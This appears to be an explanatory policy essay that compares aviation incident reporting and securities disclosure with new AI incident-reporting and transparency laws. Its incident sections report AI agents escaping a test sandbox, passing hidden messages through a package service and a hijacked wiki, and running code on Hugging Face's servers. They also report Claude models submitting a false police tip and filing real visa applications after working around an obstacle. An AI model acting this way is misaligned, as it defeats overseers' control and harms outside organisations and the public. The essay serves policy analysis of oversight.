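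Flight recorders collect evidence whether or not anyone is willing to report. American rules require airliners to carry a cockpit voice recorder and a flight data recorder, which stores dozens of measurements such as speed, altitude and control positions. Both must survive a crash and a fire. The rules specify in detail what to record, so investigators can read the data from any airline. The FAA may not use a cockpit voice recording to punish a pilot, and investigators may publish a transcript of the relevant parts but not the sound.

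The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent, in the mid-1970s, because an investigator may have to conclude that the regulator was at fault. In 2019, for example, the NTSB criticised the assumptions about pilots' reactions that the FAA had accepted for the 737 MAX. The board has up to five members, no more than three of them from the same political party. It can compel companies to hand over evidence. Manufacturers and airlines lend it engineers who know the aircraft, but it keeps their lawyers and insurers out of the investigation. Nobody may use its findings about the cause of an accident as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

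The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cannot make rules or fine anyone. It issues recommendations, and the Department of Transportation must answer those addressed to it within 90 days, though it may refuse to adopt them. Getting a recommendation adopted can be slow. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew at San Francisco nearly landed on a taxiway where four airliners were waiting. The aircraft flew again before investigators reached it, and its voice recorder, which kept only two hours, recorded over the cockpit conversation. In 2018 the NTSB recommended recorders that keep 25 hours. The FAA had still not required them in January 2024, when a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 over Oregon and investigators lost another cockpit recording because it had been overwritten. Congress wrote the 25-hour requirement into law that May.

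### Safety management and the safety record

Recorders and investigators mostly deal with what has already gone wrong, while a safety management system (SMS) is supposed to catch problems earlier. Under the FAA's management-based SMS rule, an airline chooses its own precautions but must name an accountable executive, look for hazards, assess and reduce the risks, check whether its precautions work, and give employees a confidential way to report problems. The FAA adopted the rule for airlines in 2015 and extended it to aircraft manufacturers and to charter and air-tour operators in 2024.

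The best-known evidence for learning from accidents comes from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a government-industry partnership. Its members studied past accidents by type, such as crashes into terrain by aircraft under full control. They traced the contributing causes, estimated how much risk each remedy would remove, and agreed to adopt the best ones without waiting for a rule to require them. The FAA credits this work with helping to cut the fatality risk on American commercial flights by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

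The fall was real, but nobody can say how much of it the team caused, partly because no comparable group of airlines went without the programme. An FAA rule required airliners to carry improved terrain-warning equipment by 2005, so one of the main remedies came from a prescriptive rule. Airlines were also replacing old aircraft, and accident rates had been falling for decades. The effort began after two crashes killed 340 people in 1996, and an unusually bad year tends to be followed by better ones even if nothing is done. Fatal accidents are so rare that a single crash can change the figures for a whole period.

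Even a good supply of reports does not ensure that anyone acts on them. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then reviewed data that the FAA already had and found that, between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically 85 times.

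### Incident duties for AI developers

Laws in three American states and the European Union require developers of the most capable AI models to report some incidents. The table draws on METR's (2026) comparison of these laws.

| | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Duty in force from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | 1 January 2026 |
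| New York | As in California | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | As in California | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | European AI Office | "Without undue delay"; a code of practice sets 2 to 15 days | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |

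In all three states, developers have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, about an incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York applies a "reasonable belief" standard to its 72-hour limit (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). In Illinois, the time limit starts when the developer learns enough to form such a belief (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under both rules, a developer cannot wait until it is certain, which makes them stricter than they look beside California's.

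The states share a definition of a reportable "critical safety incident", which has four branches. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists them:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer in order to get around controls or monitoring.

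A catastrophic risk here means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The deception branch requires no actual harm, but the deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

A Californian report can be very short. The law, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Members of the public may also report incidents. The state keeps the reports out of public records, and from 2027 it must publish a yearly summary without names. This resembles NASA's practice, but the clause offers developers no waiver in return for reporting.

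Europe's code of practice goes further. Developers who sign it must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, a death within 10 days, and other serious harm within 15 days. They must also explain the root cause and update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident. Separately, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to report serious incidents to national authorities.

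### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit flaws in software. It ran them with weaker safeguards than its customers' models have, in an isolated computing environment called a sandbox. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents (copies of a model, each working on a task) got out of the sandbox through a service that supplied it with software packages. They then looked for answers to the tasks on other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

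OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the sequence of events. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note for other agents in the package service. By late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages there and reaching the internet. The people who dealt with a security problem in the same service on 5 July did not know how significant this earlier activity was. Their repair happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed. Within days, the agents had a new message board and internet access again. From 11 July they ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers, 41 of them in all according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew of it. An alarm at OpenAI went off on 19 July, and two days later the company said publicly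 that its models were responsible.

No American state clearly required OpenAI to report any of this. The New York and Illinois reporting duties had not yet taken effect. Under California's law, only the provision on deceptive behaviour could apply, because nobody had died or been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. That law excludes tests designed to provoke the deceptive behaviour, but OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which was designed to measure hacking skill. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exclusion when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

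In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude more cautiously that the agents may have deceived OpenAI, but may also have been using every available means to solve their tasks without hiding anything. They find it hardest to show that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", because it caused no physical injury and little financial loss. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the incident fell below the threshold. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may be unable to tell whether such conditions are met before the investigation that the report is supposed to start.

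European law is less clear. The code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, a category that fits this incident, and OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. But the underlying duty in Article 55 of the AI Act begins only when a developer puts a model on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out. OpenAI (2026) says that a research prototype it never meant to release was behind most of the intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the European market at the time, OpenAI had a duty to report at least that model's part in the breach, though the Commission could not yet impose fines.

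Other laws cover parts of such an event. Every American state requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. But CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains that no federal law makes AI developers disclose dangerous behaviour in general.

### The false police tip

The incidents that Anthropic reported on 9 October 2026 were much less serious, so they are closer to aviation's near misses. On 18 July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in a form on the page, claiming that it might have information about a case and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit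 submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

The tip went to spam and never reached detectives. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

In another case, a Claude model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and that the department processed none of them. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Anthropic described most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", meaning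 that the model works around an obstacle instead of stopping.

The state laws would probably not have required a report of either case, even if all three had been in force. Nobody was hurt, and nothing suggests that the models were deceiving Anthropic. Haiku 4.5 is also one of the company's smaller models and may fall below the 10²⁶ threshold. California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with such models.

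Shorter deadlines would have made little difference. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false tip and another nine to tell the police. A 72-hour limit would have removed at most six of those 81 days, because it runs only from when the developer finds out. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach two days after its alarm, faster than any of the state laws requires. The harmful delay came earlier, between late May and July, when one team had seen the warning signs but the people who needed them had not understood them. United's warning had similarly stayed inside the company.

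Outsiders are sometimes the first to notice an AI incident. In spring 2026, OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki and filled it with about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another for two months. Independent researchers found the posts. OpenAI later filed a report with the European Commission, which would not say when it received the report. The Next Web notes that the code of practice sets no obvious deadline for reporting a model that misbehaves without causing measurable harm.

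### Protected reports of near misses

AI most plainly lacks a counterpart to ASRS. Murdick and Vogel (2025), in *AI needs the equivalent of the 'black box' in aviation*, proposed copying aviation's combination of mandatory reports for high-risk incidents and confidential, non-punitive reports for the rest. Developers have since shared some information without such a system. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched its own test records, found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, and urged other developers to check their records too (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

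In September OpenAI adopted a procedure that lets any employee flag misbehaviour by a model. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI released six reports at the start. The procedure is useful, but the company decides what to publish and sets no deadline for complicated cases, which are likely to include the worst ones.

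A company also has reasons to keep quiet. The Hugging Face incident led a safety group to sue OpenAI, which calls the suit meritless. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that the European Commission has tried to reassure developers that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But the Commission can fine the companies that send it reports up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. NASA cannot fine the pilots who report to it. In October, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put an under secretary at the Department of War in charge of designing the process. A developer that complied would report to the same administration that restricted Mythos and Fable in June.

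ASRS would not transfer easily to AI, even with a neutral agency in NASA's place. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing a name from a report usually hides who filed it. There are so few frontier developers that describing a model's escape from a test environment might be enough to identify the company. A waiver of penalties would also be less useful to a developer than to a pilot, because there are so few AI rules to break. Lawmakers could offer protection from lawsuits instead, but that might leave the victims of a careless company without compensation.

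Arnold and Llerena would first widen the duty to report to cover incidents that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security, even when nobody has been harmed. To limit the burden, a developer could send a short notice first and the details later, and could combine lesser incidents in periodic, anonymous reports. They also want agencies to have the power to revise the list of reportable incidents as they learn which ones matter. OpenAI has moved some way in this direction. In August it asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation, according to Goryachev (2026). In the US Senate, a bill would require companies to report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

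### Logs and investigators for AI

Investigators of an AI incident can read the model's actions, the commands it ran, and its chain of thought, the text that many models write while working on a problem. OpenAI reconstructed the July events largely from such records. It later found that its automated monitor for chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but the company had not been running that monitor on these tests, and nobody was reading the records at the time.

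No law requires frontier developers to keep these records in a common format or to store them where outsiders could later obtain them. Murdick and Vogel's "black box" would need both. It would also need to be used with some caution, because an aircraft's recorder stores physical measurements, whereas a chain of thought is produced by the model and may leave out what determined the model's behaviour. Logs of commands and network traffic are more dependable, but they show what an agent did rather than why.

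AI also has no investigator with the NTSB's powers. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident and published their own report, but they did so by agreement with OpenAI and had no legal power to demand evidence. GovAI found that the voluntary investigations of 2026 produced concrete lessons, but that their limited scope left important questions open. It also found that European law does not require an independent investigation. Arnold and Llerena want authorities to have investigative powers so that they can find out, for instance, how hard the sandbox was to escape and whether the developer had seen similar incidents before.

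An AI accident investigator would require few new rules about how to build AI, but it would need the same scarce experts as an agency that approves models before release. It would also have to publish enough to be useful without revealing to attackers how a break-in worked.

### Safety management instead of testing before release?

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks AI regulation should focus mainly on monitoring what models do after release, rather than on testing them beforehand. In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Stoica (2026) argues that a general-purpose model can perform any number of tasks with any number of tools, some of which do not exist when it is tested, so no test can cover them all. He also argues that, since societies do not lock people up for being capable of crime, regulators should respond to what AI systems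 do.

Stoica calls the alternative an AI Safety Management System. Independent assessors would continuously check how AI systems behave in real use. Developers' obligations would grow with a system's autonomy and impact. Those who monitored their systems, disclosed incidents and repaired faults in good faith would get legal protection. Testing before release would remain as a baseline. Stoica has co-founded several AI companies, including Databricks, so he has a business interest in how strictly governments control releases.

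The events of 2026 support part of the case for continuous assessment. When OpenAI's agents escaped, the company learned things that its planned test was not designed to measure, and Anthropic's false tip came from a harmless-looking exercise that few regulators would have thought to examine. But both incidents happened during the developers' own work. A system that monitored models only after release would have missed the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, so continuous assessment would have to start during training.

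The comparison with crime is weaker, because police can arrest someone who commits a crime, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that turns out to help people make weapons. Aviation's safety management systems (SMS) also offer no precedent for giving up approval, since the FAA requires them in addition to type certification.

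## Mandatory disclosure in securities law and in AI law

Aviation regulators approve each design and also require incident reports and safety management. American securities law also began with official approval. Kansas passed the first comprehensive state law on share sales in 1911. By 1933, according to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, 47 of the 48 states had such laws. Most of these "blue sky" laws allowed merit review, which let state officials bar a share offering they thought unsound even if the company had been honest about it.

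Congress chose disclosure when it wrote a federal securities law after the crash of 1929. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company with poor prospects may sell its shares at any price buyers will pay if it describes the business fully and truthfully. The act also makes it unlawful to tell buyers that the federal government has approved the investment.

Apple Computer faced both federal and state regulation when it first sold shares to the public in December 1980. It satisfied the federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but Massachusetts barred its residents from buying shares in the offering. According to the R Street Institute's *If we had it to do over again*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report of the time, the shares failed several state tests meant to exclude fashionable companies without solid earnings. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give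 a simpler reason, that the price was too high. Apple registered its shares in 27 states and did not try to in six others known for strict review, including Texas and Illinois.

R Street treats the episode as a warning that officials cannot foresee which companies will succeed. Officials plainly could not foresee it in this case, but people remember the case because Apple became so valuable. Judging merit review fairly would also require knowing what happened to the less famous companies that Massachusetts turned away.

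In 1996, Congress stopped the states from applying merit review to shares listed on the main national exchanges. A year later, the SEC still counted about 40 states that reviewed the merits of other offerings, according to the law professor Rutheford Campbell. For more than 60 years, a company selling shares nationwide often needed the approval of state officials as well as a complete federal filing. This weakens the claim that infrastructure alone governed securities, although the federal part of the system fits that claim better than anything in aviation does.

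### How securities disclosure works

A company that wants to sell shares to the public files a registration statement with the SEC. On the standard form, S-1, the company describes its business and risks, its managers and their pay, its largest shareholders, and how it intends to use the money. It also includes accounts that an outside auditor has checked. SEC staff comment on anything missing or unclear, and the company amends the filing. The company can sell the shares once the statement takes effect. The SEC can stop an offering because the statement is false or incomplete, but not because the shares look like a bad investment.

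A registration statement soon goes out of date. The 1933 act made no provision for updating it, although far more money changed hands in existing shares than in new ones, according to a history held by the SEC Historical Society (1975). Congress added continuing disclosure duties in 1934. A listed company now files an annual report, quarterly reports and, usually within four business days, a notice of certain major events, such as the departure of its chief executive.

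All of these documents go into EDGAR, a database that anyone can search for free. Companies also attach standard computer-readable labels to the figures in their accounts, so a program can collect the same figure for thousands of companies.

The SEC and shareholders can sue companies that lie in these documents, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. If a registration statement contains an important falsehood, people who bought the shares can sue for their losses without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares are liable too, unless they can show that they investigated properly. Investors who sue over later reports have to prove intent or recklessness. The chief executive and the finance chief must personally certify the annual and quarterly reports.

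### Did disclosure help investors?

For 30 years most scholars assumed that mandatory securities disclosure worked. The economist George Stigler challenged that assumption in a 1964 article that Jackson (2024) calls a turning point in academic views of the SEC. According to ProMarket, a publication on competition and regulation, Stigler concluded that registration had "no important effect" on the quality of new securities.

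Stigler reasoned that if the 1933 act kept bad offerings off the market, people who bought new shares should have done better after it than before. He compared shares issued in 1923–28 with shares issued in 1949–55 and found that both groups lost about a fifth of their value relative to the market within a year. Gregg Jarrell later reached a similar conclusion and found no useful effect in the 1930s either, according to a summary from the Cato Institute, which favours free markets.

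The design has serious weaknesses. A depression and a world war separate the two periods, and much besides the disclosure rules changed between them. Average returns may also be the wrong measure. If buyers in the 1920s knew that some offerings were frauds but could not tell which, they would have paid less for all of them, and their average return might have been no worse than under honest disclosure. The benefit of mandatory disclosure would then appear as a narrower range of returns. Stigler's figures showed a narrower range after the war. Carol Simon found the same narrowing in a 1989 study, along with better average returns on the shares of new companies that traded outside the New York Stock Exchange.

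George Benston tested the effect of the 1934 act in a 1973 article. About 62% of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange published their sales figures before the act required it. If the requirement gave investors valuable information, the share prices of the other 38% should have behaved differently from those of the first group once it took effect. Benston found no significant difference. But nearly all of these companies already published balance sheets and profits, so the test covered only a modest increase in disclosure. The act's penalties for fraud also applied to both groups, so comparing them could not detect any benefit the penalties brought to both.

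The strongest evidence for disclosure comes from 1964, when Congress extended most of the rules for listed companies to larger companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers rather than on an exchange. For the first time, these companies had to give shareholders audited accounts, information before shareholder votes, and details of insiders' holdings and trades (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jørgensen 2004, early draft). The requirements did not change for companies on the two main exchanges or for some over-the-counter companies, which gave researchers a comparison group that Stigler had lacked.

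The published version, *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (2006), found that the most affected companies' shares rose about 3.5% more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. From when the law was first proposed until it took effect, their shares gained between 11.5% and 22.1% relative to those of unaffected listed companies. Greenstone and colleagues, who gave the same range in a 2005 working paper, adjusted it for overall market movements and for the different returns that investors typically earn on small companies, cheap shares and shares that have recently risen.

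Compliance costs money, so a useless rule should have lowered share prices slightly. In an article for a general audience, Greenstone and colleagues concluded that the benefits substantially outweighed the costs. They could not tell how much of the gain came from insiders who had enriched themselves at other shareholders' expense. This hardly matters to an outside shareholder, but a transfer from insiders does not make society as a whole richer. The 1964 law also did more than require disclosure. For example, it made insiders hand back profits they made by buying and selling their company's shares within a six-month period.

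Benston's findings and those of Greenstone's team may both be right, because the companies they studied differed in how much they already disclosed. A disclosure law has little effect on a company that already publishes most of what the law requires, but it can have a large effect on a secretive one. The largest AI developers published safety frameworks before any law required them to, so a disclosure law may affect them less than it affects developers that had published nothing.

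### People who do not read

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made a much broader attack in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and a later book. They looked at disclosures meant to help ordinary people make decisions, such as loan terms, medical consent forms and website privacy policies. Most people do not read these documents, and many who try cannot understand them. Legislators nevertheless keep adding more, because disclosure costs the government little and offends few voters. Each new form also leaves people with less attention for the others. Shortening the forms helps less than one might hope, because the choices are still complicated and a short form has to leave out information that matters to some people.

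Few private investors read a company's annual report, but professional fund managers do, and the trades they make on what they find move the share price. A person who has read nothing therefore still pays a price that reflects much of the report. This works because accounts use comparable units, some readers have a great deal of money at stake, and companies risk heavy penalties for lying. Disclosure by AI developers has to be judged by whether it meets the same conditions.

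### What AI developers must publish

California's law, which took effect in January 2026, became the model for New York and Illinois. All three states impose their main duties on "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. In the European Union, most of the detail is in the AI Act's code of practice.

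The table uses the text of the California law from AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). For the other state laws, it relies on accounts from two law firms, Davis Polk's for New York and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish and follow it, from January 2026 | Publish and follow it, from January 2027 | Publish and follow it, from January 2028 | Under the code, send it to the European AI Office and publish a summary if this is needed to reduce serious risks |
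| Report on a new model | Publish by the day of release | Publish on release | Publish before release; large developers must use a computer-readable format | Under the code, send it to the AI Office and publish a summary if needed |
| Filing that identifies the company | None | Every two years | Every year | Notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the size threshold |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

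A frontier AI framework is a document in which a developer explains how it handles catastrophic risk. It must cover, among other things, how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what precautions it then takes, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. A Californian developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

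The report on a new model gives basic information, such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments in it and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They separately send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

These laws combine disclosure with a management-based rule. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and California can fine it if it doesn't. This gives the company a reason to promise little or to write vaguely. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, and therefore the California law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that also had greater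 autonomy, and acknowledged that its wording was ambiguous. Companies have less room for such an argument about their financial accounts, because they don't write the accounting standards themselves.

### Risk has no common unit

A fund manager can compare the profits of an airline and a bakery because both report them in dollars under the same accounting standards. Catastrophic risk has no such unit. In 2025 OpenAI sorted dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical", Anthropic assigned its models to numbered safety levels, and Google DeepMind used a list of "critical capability levels". Each company wrote its own definitions and chose its own tests, so readers could not tell from these categories whose model was more dangerous.

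The state laws leave this largely unchanged. They require developers to describe how they define their thresholds but do not set common ones. Model reports are comparable only on items such as release dates and supported languages, which reveal nothing about danger. Illinois's computer-readable format will make the reports easier to collect, but it will not make results comparable when the tests measure different things. Guha and colleagues warned that disclosure laws may require information that nobody can yet produce, and that agencies need technical staff to decide what to require and to check the answers.

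The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known measure of developers' openness, avoids the problem by counting what they publish. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 questions, such as whether it reveals how much computing power it used in training. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The large frontier developers scored in the middle. Companies generally revealed least about their training data, their computing power and their models' effects after release.

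The fall occurred partly because the researchers changed many of the index's questions and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. Even so, the figures show little sign of improvement. The 2025 edition appeared just before the California law took effect, so it provides a baseline for the new duties but no evidence of their effects. A company with a high score can still have an unsafe model, just as a company with excellent accounts can lose money every year.

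The evidence for 2026 concerns the frameworks' content more than their length. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, finds that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its own safety commitments in the past two years. In February, for instance, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. The California law requires a company to explain such a change publicly but does not prevent it.

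### Who has a reason to read?

An investor who learns from an annual report that a company is in trouble can sell the shares immediately. The people most at risk from a dangerous AI model may have no comparable choice. If criminals use a model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients were probably never the developer's customers, and reading its framework would not have made them safer.

Customers who read AI companies' disclosures put much weaker pressure on them to reduce catastrophic risk than investors put on companies to avoid fraud. Most customers care chiefly about whether a model works well and what it costs, and a model that is slightly more likely to help a terrorist can write software just as well. Some readers do have leverage. A bank that buys access to a model may compare suppliers, an insurer may refuse cover, and an engineer may decline a job. Journalists and rival companies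 also look for embarrassing admissions.

The better argument for these laws is that the government itself will read the documents. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a legislature that acts early may entrench a bad rule, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. California's law is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. The report does not treat the law as sufficient, and recommends that California strengthen independent evaluation, ensure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

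The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that no existing or proposed American law requires a developer's precautions to be adequate. Federal securities law has the same limit, since it lets a company sell terrible shares if it describes them honestly. The justification there is that the buyer agreed to the risk, but people harmed by an AI model usually haven't.

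### Penalties for false statements

California bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they are following their frameworks. A company is not liable for a statement that was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith.

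Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York originally set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but cut them to $1 million and $3 million before the law took effect. New York's law also prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, but Davis Polk found that it provides no means of enforcing that prohibition. The state can, however, fine a large developer for a false statement about its compliance with its own framework.

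Penalties also won't deter companies from lying if nobody can discover the lies. Companies may black out parts of the documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will see the full versions. California protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report violations or serious dangers to the authorities, and requires large developers to set up a channel for anonymous complaints. New York's law has no such protection.

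### A registry that the public cannot read

A law need not make information public if the disclosure is meant mainly for officials. In 2023, for example, Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a confidential model registry. It would record the computing power and amount of data used for training, the number of parameters, the sources of the data, the developer's tests, and what the developer knew about the model's abilities and risks. Developers would face penalties for fraud or incomplete answers.

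Confidentiality allows companies to reveal more. A developer that would redact its training data in a public report might disclose it to a government registry, much as it reports its finances to the tax authorities. Officials who could compare every developer's filings would also notice patterns that no single company could. If one developer reported a dangerous ability that others had not yet tested for, the registry could suspend the affected models while their developers checked for it.

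Business customers would do much of the enforcement, because a business that bought an unregistered model would face a penalty. Even foreign developers would then have a reason to register if they wanted American customers. American employers already have a similar duty to check that a new worker has the right to work, and banks must check that a company exists before opening an account for it. For suspension to work, customers might need software that checks a model's registration every time they use it over the internet. Such checks would work less well for an open-weight model that a business had downloaded and ran privately, and Hadfield leaves open whether that business should have to check.

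Hadfield wrote that the United States had no registration system specifically for AI. New York and Illinois will move closer to having one in January 2027, when large developers must start filing their names, addresses and owners. These filings register companies rather than models, and customers have no duty to consult them. But New York's financial regulator, which will run the state's system, can demand further information, so it could build something more like Hadfield's registry without a new law.

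Size is an awkward way to decide which models belong in a registry because the criteria may not track risk, as Guha and colleagues caution. The number of covered models may also become a problem. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed the states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered, which is difficult when only the developer knows how much computing power it used.

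If a registry is secret, independent researchers cannot use it to find a developer's mistakes, and voters cannot tell whether officials ignored a warning.

### Anthropic's duties to its shareholders

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so it must now meet disclosure duties under both securities law and AI law. It must publish audited annual accounts, quarterly reports and a discussion of the main risks to the business. It must report major events promptly, including a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. Its directors and senior managers must disclose their trades in its shares. If the company gives important information to selected investors, it generally has to make that information public.

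Some of these disclosures will reveal things that AI laws do not require companies to disclose. Investors will want to know how much Anthropic spends on computing power, how far it depends on a few large customers or suppliers, and which lawsuits could hurt it. A false statement about safety could also become much more expensive. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion makes a false statement to conceal a serious safety failure, and its shares fall by 1% when the truth comes out. Its shareholders have lost $10 billion and may sue, whereas California's maximum penalty for the false statement is $1 million.

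But securities law protects people in their role as investors. It usually requires companies to disclose only material information, meaning information a reasonable investor would probably consider important. For an uncertain event, courts weigh how likely it is against how much it would matter to the company. Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police would almost certainly not have been material. Companies also have no general duty to reveal everything investors would like to know. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that withholding information violates the SEC's main anti-fraud rule on misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading.

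The risk to shareholders can also be far smaller than the risk to the public, because shareholders cannot lose more than they invested. Suppose that a $1 trillion company's model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage to the public is $10 billion a year. The shareholders' expected loss is at most $1 billion, or 0.1% of the value of their shares, which could easily be small compared with the ordinary risks of a technology company. If the same model were expected to earn several billion dollars, a well-informed investor might want the company to release it.

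California's AI law does not count a fall in the value of shares towards its $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Delaware law, which governs its internal affairs, requires it to report on that purpose at least every two years. This comes closer to disclosure on the public's behalf, but the company owes the report to its shareholders, and its directors choose the standards for measuring their own progress unless its charter or bylaws provide otherwise.

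### Free speech and forced disclosure

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. Courts are most lenient when the government requires a seller to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in its advertising, under a test the Supreme Court set out in *Zauderer* (1985). Such a requirement must be reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and must not be too burdensome. Courts have generally accepted ordinary financial disclosure requirements.

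A disclosure law is more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge when it requires companies to state judgements rather than facts. In 2014 and again in 2015, a federal appeals court in Washington struck down part of an SEC rule on minerals whose sale might finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The SEC could require companies to investigate their supplies, but not to declare that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The court regarded this declaration as more than a neutral fact because it implied moral responsibility for a war.

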